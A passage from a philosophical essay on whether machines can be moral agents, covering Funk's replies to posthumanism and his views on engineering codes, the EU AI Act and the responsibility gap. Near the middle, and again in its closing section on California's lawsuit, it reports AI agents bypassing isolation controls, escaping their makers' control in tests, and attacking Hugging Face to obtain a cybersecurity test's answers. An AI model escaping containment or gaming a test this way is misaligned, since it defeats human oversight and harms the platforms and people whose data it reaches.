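Good scores are even weaker evidence that a model stands by its judgements. Stenseke cites a 2022 study in which language models tailored their moral judgements to the user's political identity. This could be useful in a care system, since Misselhorn wants such a system to adopt its user's values, but in a person we would call it a lack of principle. A nurse can respect a resident's wishes and still refuse to do something she thinks is wrong. A system that simply adopts its user's standards, however well it applies them, has none of its own on which to base a refusal.

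### Agency beyond humans

Posthumanists criticise humanism and its picture of the human being. Unlike transhumanists, they do not aim to improve humans through technology.

Karen Barad's "agential realism" builds on the ideas of the physicist Niels Bohr. In quantum physics, whether an electron behaves as a wave or a particle depends on the experimental arrangement, so a physicist cannot describe it from a neutral point outside the experiment. Barad generalises this idea, arguing that people, instruments and matter take shape through their involvement with one another, and that agency belongs to that involvement, not to separate individuals who had it beforehand. For Barad, matter itself acts and has a history. In passages Funk quotes, Barad also objects to the habit of using language to decide what exists.

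Suppose a care home installs a pill dispenser that locks ten minutes after it beeps. A resident with painful knees can no longer reach it in time, so she misses her tablets. Nobody decided that she should. The dispenser, the corridor and the staff rota produced the result together, and anyone looking for a person who decided it will miss this. If "agency" means making this kind of difference, the dispenser has some.

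Rosi Braidotti's reasons are more political. She opposes Eurocentrism, colonialism and the assumption of a single, unified human subject. Humanists modelled their picture of the human being on European men while claiming to speak for everyone. Braidotti wants to replace that picture with a subject that exists only through its connections with others, including animals, ecosystems and machines. According to Funk, she hopes this will restore a bond among all human beings. So she does not want to put computers above people, and neither she nor Barad needs to show that a chatbot has beliefs.

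### Funk's replies to posthumanism

Funk thinks posthumanism contributes constructively to ethics when people use it as a method of sceptical criticism. He credits Barad with helping to put the human observer in the natural sciences into perspective, and he takes Braidotti's work as a reminder to develop an AI ethics that isn't Eurocentric. He thinks feminist, postcolonial and posthumanist critics can help people notice moral ways of life they would otherwise overlook, and so strengthen democratic societies. He objects to posthumanism when the method becomes a doctrine.

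Barad partly concedes Funk's point about still writing as a human for humans. In a footnote that Funk quotes, Barad admits that it would be surprising if the attempted "quantum leap" out of humanism escaped humanism's pull. But the point is little evidence about what has agency. Plants turn towards the light even though the botanists who describe this also write as humans for humans.

Funk's objection about responsibility is stronger. He argues that if all matter has "action" and "history", these terms no longer pick out anything for which someone could be held responsible. Courts have to establish what happened and then ask who is guilty, and a theory in which everything acts doesn't help them with the second step. He sees the same danger in Braidotti. If people may not distinguish themselves from machines as their makers, nobody is responsible for technology any more. Injustice then becomes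 one relation among others, and rational criticism and personal courage can do nothing against it.

A posthumanist could answer that describing how a dispenser contributed to a missed dose doesn't excuse the manager who bought it. That is right, since contributing to an outcome is not the same as deserving blame. But Funk cites a passage in which Barad goes beyond description, writing that "we" are responsible for the marks left on bodies and expressly including non-human material agents in this "we". Funk concludes that machines would then be at least as important as other people. This goes too far, because sharing responsibility with something doesn't make it equally important. But he is right that Barad needs to explain how matter could be responsible.

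Funk uses the term "posthumanist fallacy" (translated) for treating technical information processing as a moral agent on a level with human beings. He considers this a category error that also defeats the posthumanists' own purpose. Computers embody formal language and means-end reasoning, which come from the same scientific tradition that posthumanists want to leave behind, so treating computers as moral agents gives that tradition more authority. This is Funk's most original point against posthumanists, but it applies only to those who extend moral agency to computers as well as to forests and rivers.

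Funk also argues that the debate distracts people from injustice towards other people. He mentions threats to privacy, war, environmental destruction, deepfakes in elections and discrimination by opaque machine-learning systems. Since failing to act is also an act, anyone who sets these problems aside for the sake of equality between humans and machines has to justify it. This argument about priorities has some force, but it doesn't show that the posthumanists are wrong about agency. It is also a little unfair to Braidotti, who is concerned with injustice between people from the start.

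### Whether the replies reach functional accounts

Most of these replies don't apply to Misselhorn. She begins with the ordinary concept of human action and asks how much of it a machine could satisfy, so writing from a human standpoint doesn't count against her. She doesn't treat machines as equal to people, and she denies that they can bear responsibility. Her project also isn't an obvious distraction from human needs, since she wants to help frail people live at home for longer.

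The objection about responsibility does apply to Misselhorn, in a different form. A functional moral agent makes moral decisions, but nobody can hold it responsible for them, so she also separates moral action from responsibility, and does so openly. If a moral agent is defined as a being that others can hold responsible, her functional agents are not moral agents. She could rightly reply that engineers need a word to distinguish a kitchen timer from a system that weighs a man's independence against his health. But "moral agent" is a risky choice because, as she herself observes, people too easily take robots for beings with thoughts, motives and feelings like their own.

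A bolder functionalist might say that a machine that did everything a responsible person does, including answering for its mistakes, would be a full moral agent. Calling this a category error only repeats that machines belong in a different category, which the functionalist denies. Funk's 2024 replies to posthumanism contain no further argument, so he has to answer this functionalist with his claims about living bodies and personal knowledge.

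Funk disagrees with Misselhorn less than their conclusions suggest. He allows that machines might partly simulate lived moral knowledge, and she claims only that they can have a functional equivalent of moral action. Both could be describing the same care system, but they would still disagree about whether to call it an agent, and probably about how much of Bruno's care to leave to it.

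## Rules, engineering and human responsibility

If Funk is right, engineers cannot build a moral agent, but they still make many decisions that affect how well people live with machines. For example, someone has to decide how long a care robot waits before it calls for help, and whether the night nurse can see why it called.

Funk does not want philosophers to take these decisions away from engineers. In his 2024 essay on the AI Act, he welcomes ethical assessments that come out of technical and industrial practice, and he thinks it would be presumptuous to turn ethics into an elite academic sport. He has also worked with engineers. The University of Vienna lists a 2020 paper on trust between people and robots that he wrote with Coeckelbergh and the roboticists Dieber and Pichler.

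*Nichtwissen ist Macht!* gives a reason for such cooperation. In it, Funk describes a "moralistic fallacy" (translated), the mistake of looking only at what ought to happen and ignoring the means of achieving it. A philosopher may show that residents must be able to refuse a reminder, but an engineer has to find out whether a man with a tremor can press the button. The two kinds of work also overlap. Choosing a fall detector's threshold requires answering both a technical question, how many false alarms the detector produces, and a moral one, how many of them a resident should put up with so that it misses fewer falls.

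### Functional options and human oversight

Funk thinks engineers can serve moral ends in this way but cannot put ethics into the machine itself, because an AI system has only a limited set of functional options. To "operationalise" ethics, engineers would have to turn it into steps that the system can carry out. A care robot can repeat a medication reminder, wait or call somebody, so every moral consideration has to lead to one of those outputs. A nurse can also change the options, for example by sitting down with the resident or asking the doctor whether the resident needs the tablets at all.

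This describes simple care robots well, but someone with few options can still choose morally among them, as a prisoner can when deciding whether to share his only piece of bread. The newest systems also have many options, since an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs can do things its developers never listed. In 2026, experimental OpenAI models bypassed the controls that should have isolated them from the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

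Funk links machines' limited options to the fact that human oversight is central to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand what a system is doing, override it and stop it. Funk's support for oversight is sounder than this reason for it, because a machine with many more options gives people more cause to watch it, although it is also harder to watch.

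Funk sees the oversight rule as resting on Hans Lenk's point that learning alone does not produce a fully responsible moral person. Lenk describes such a person as a bearer of "moral-practical reason" (translated), a Kantian term for the ability to act on principles that one recognises as binding. A spam filter learns without this ability. It uses the messages its user deletes to get better at matching a standard that somebody gave it, but it does not evaluate whether the standard is good. Frühbauer (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Autonomie und Verantwortung*, ties accountability to autonomy, which also requires more than learning.

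Lenk's claim is narrow and correct. It doesn't rule out a system becoming responsible in some other way, so it gives limited support to Funk's denial that any machine could. It better supports the practical rule that a system having learned a lot is no reason to hand responsibility over to it.

Even a machine that bears no responsibility is not neutral. Funk claims that technology embodies its makers' values, and he cites the political theorist Langdon Winner in support. Winner's 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", goes further. It describes a mechanical tomato harvester from the University of California that suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, but Winner did not think that anyone had plotted against the small growers. An artefact can therefore favour some people over others without reflecting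 anybody's values, and an inspector who asks only what the makers wanted will miss such effects.

### A code for engineers and laws for robots

Makers can also write their values down in codes. Funk's 2022 book discusses two, one from the German engineers' association VDI and one from science fiction. Maring (2021), in *Ethikkodizes*, dates the VDI's "Ethical Principles of the Engineering Profession" to 2002. The principles make engineers responsible for the consequences of their professional work and set priorities for conflicts. Human rights come before utility, the public good before private interests, and sufficient safety before function and profit.

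Isaac Asimov addressed his three laws to the robots in his stories. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Both codes rank values, but an engineer has to judge what "sufficient" safety means for a particular bridge or robot. She can break the code, and her colleagues can blame her for it. Asimov's robots have the laws built in. In his story "Runaround", a robot receives a casual order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place. The order and the robot's self-protection balance exactly, so it runs in circles until a man risks his life and the first law overrides both. A care-home robot that could never allow harm through inaction could not let Bruno refuse his heart tablet.

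The VDI's principles apply to the decision to build Asimov's laws into a robot, because an engineer makes that decision. This code for humans therefore comes first, even if the robot follows Asimov's laws perfectly.

Funk regards guidelines as an integral part of engineers' responsibility, provided that engineers also have the moral skill to use them. He again quotes Lenk, who considered moral judgement indispensable when people disagree about priorities or have conflicting interests. Funk sees parallels with the debates of the 1980s and 1990s about disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger. The Challenger case suggests that, besides guidelines and moral judgement, engineers need the power to stop a launch, or legal protection when they go public. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching in the cold because they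 feared that rubber seals would fail. They were right, but managers overruled them and seven people died.

Funk took up the question of standards in *What is robot ethics and can it be standardized* because of international efforts to regulate robotics and AI. His distinction between morality, ethics and code suggests that robot ethics can be partly standardised. A committee can standardise a code or a procedure. The British standard BS 8611, for instance, gives designers a list of 20 ethical hazards, including deception and loss of privacy, with advice on how to reduce each risk. But two teams could follow this procedure faithfully and still disagree about whether a talking robot deceives a resident with dementia. Funk writes in the 2024 essay that guidelines, too, have to be lived by people.

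### The AI Act and "checklist ethics"

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones and mainly requires transparency for many others. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must show that their products comply, and common European standards are meant to specify how.

Funk accepts much of this. He notes that, like technology assessment, the Act assesses particular applications rather than AI in general, and that uniform rules give manufacturers legal certainty. He also credits it with drawing more attention to ethics. People who used to hear "Ethics, what do you need that for?" can now refer to the EU's requirements.

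The Act entered into force in August 2024, a few months before Funk's essay appeared, and applies in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, including the oversight duties that Funk endorses, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

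Funk mainly criticizes the Act for reducing a complex field too much to managing risks. He agrees with the legal and policy scholars Barbara Prainsack and Nikolaus Forgó, who argue that regulators should weigh a technology's public benefits as well as its risks. For Funk, ethics includes thinking ahead about what people want from AI. For example, a regulator who checks only whether a care robot is safe may never consider whether residents would prefer another nurse.

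Funk also warns against "checklist ethics", a term he takes from the sociologist Helga Nowotny. Companies practise it when they consider their moral responsibility fulfilled once they have ticked the boxes for fairness and trustworthiness. For example, a care home could tick "human oversight" because a nurse is on duty at night, even if she has 40 residents to look after and no time to look at the screen. Funk writes that "guidelines don't listen" (translated), and he worries that Europeans who export their guidelines could repeat colonial patterns by ignoring the moral knowledge of other cultures.

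This is a good argument against relying on a checklist alone, but a weaker one against having a checklist. Pilots and surgeons use checklists because skilled people forget things, and a written duty gives a resident's family something to point to when the home has broken it. Funk goes too far when he writes that anyone who reduces AI ethics to ticking off guidelines ultimately violates human rights, because a lazy compliance officer may do a poor job without violating anybody's rights.

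Funk distinguishes this problem from the misuse of ethics by industry. Some companies, he argues, use "ethics washing" to win acceptance for new products, or offer voluntary commitments to keep binding law soft. Dominant companies can also use regulation to keep competitors small. These complaints support different conclusions. If companies prefer voluntary ethics because it costs them little, that is a reason for more binding law from above, but Funk fears such law will displace everyday moral practice. He could answer that a law can set strict requirements for results and still let people work out how to meet them, but he doesn't say which parts of the Act he would make stricter.

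His remedy is a dialogue between people with technical, political and ethical knowledge. He thinks their different experience matters more than their degrees, and he wants to combine explicit guidelines with the moral knowledge that people use every day. For the care robot, the manufacturer and the regulator would talk with the nurses and with residents like Bruno. They might learn that he minds the robot's voice more than its reminders, which they would not have learned from any standard. Funk doesn't explain who decides if they disagree. The manufacturer will usually have the most money and know the most about the product, so a dialogue without rules could become another form of the lobbying he criticises.

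### Training the people in charge

Human oversight is of little use if the overseer cannot judge what she sees. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Funk's 2025 essay on media education addresses the training, which he thinks should include much more than technical instruction. He writes that AI is regulated by practised, mature people, not by an AI that is "trained" on data but has had no practice.

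Funk proposes training in dialogue and in handling ambivalence. Pupils would work with literature open to several readings, put on plays and do role-play, so that they learn to change perspective and tolerate questions without a clear answer. Funk takes the idea of "ambiguity training" from Thomas Bauer, a historian of Islamic culture who thinks people tolerate ambiguity less well today than in earlier times. The programme also has a scientific half, in which pupils check claims for consistency and study historical sources, because Funk doesn't want openness to many voices to become indifference to truth. ChatGPT and other "verbal calculators" (translated) could take over routine work and leave schools more time for conversation.

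Funk expects these skills to matter for moderating social media, for professional regulation and standardisation (including under the AI Act), and for ordinary citizens who use AI services. The proposal fits his view that people acquire moral knowledge by practice. But he gives no evidence that acting in school plays makes people better at noticing later when a machine is wrong. The night nurse needs to tolerate an unclear situation, but she also has to decide within minutes whether to wake a doctor. Rehearsing real alarms and failures would probably help her more, and she would still need enough colleagues.

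### The responsibility gap

Even if Funk is right that machines cannot be moral agents, it doesn't follow that people are responsible for what machines do. An earthquake isn't a moral agent, and nobody is to blame for it.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that something similar can happen with learning machines. We can fairly blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The makers of a learning system don't write its behaviour line by line, and the system may go on changing after they sell it. Neither they nor its users can then predict what it will do, so no human can fairly be blamed for what it does, and the machine can't be blamed either. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". Lenk's point makes the gap harder to close, because learning takes control away from people without making the machine able to take responsibility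 in their place.

Military robots are the standard test case for questions of responsibility. Funk uses a combat robot as one example in his chapter on individual and collective responsibility in *Angewandte Ethik und Technikbewertung*, and Lübbecke (2019), in *Kampfroboter*, asks who is responsible for what such systems do as they become more autonomous. Suppose an army robot has learned to recognise armed fighters and shoots a farmer carrying a spade. The programmers did not choose this target, and the commander only ordered a patrol.

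The commander's defence depends on what she had to foresee. Suppose tests have shown that the robot mistakes one civilian in a thousand for a fighter, and she expects it to meet 5,000 civilians. She cannot know whom it will shoot, but she should expect about five wrongful shootings. If she sends it out anyway, she is responsible for accepting them. The rate of errors can often be predicted even when the individual errors cannot. If nobody has run the tests, sending out the robot is already reckless.

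A gap in responsibility remains if everyone took reasonable care and the robot failed in a way that no test had suggested. People also have accidents for which nobody is to blame, but here the army has replaced a soldier with a machine, and the farmer's family has lost someone who could have answered for the shot. This is a good reason to leave the decision to fire with a person, as Funk's support for oversight would suggest, provided that the person can really decide. A soldier who has two seconds to confirm a target that the machine has chosen has hardly any control and will still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

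Many people often contribute to the outcome, from the programmers to the minister who bought the robot. In *Nichtwissen ist Macht!*, Funk reads Polanyi as a forerunner of the idea of collective long-term responsibility, which Funk associates with Lenk and the philosopher Hans Jonas. The idea suits such cases, but Funk doesn't say how to divide the responsibility, and if everyone has only a small share, it may have no practical effect.

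### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts often avoid that division by focusing on the company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days in July. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they accessed five customer datasets.

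The complaint describes AI agents as software that performs tasks with limited human direction. This is autonomy in the descriptive sense, so Bonta can say that agents attacked a platform without accusing the agents themselves. His accusations concern people's conduct. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. Separately, 15 states have demanded transparency and accountability from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

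The case against OpenAI doesn't require that anyone foresaw this particular attack. The complaint alleges that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control more than 80 times in tests, as the company itself told investigators, and that it had made only 27 of these cases public. If many of these happened before July, the company knew what kind of thing could happen, like the commander who has seen the test results. The defence that nobody could have expected the attack is stronger if most happened later. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, and that it has since introduced more isolated test environments and additional monitoring. The allegations have yet to be proved.

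The suit supports Funk insofar as a state is treating the maker as answerable for its agents' conduct, but it is weaker evidence about moral blame. Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. He wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A judge could grant all of this without finding that any particular engineer or manager deserves blame, so even a complete victory for California would not settle who, if anyone, is to blame.
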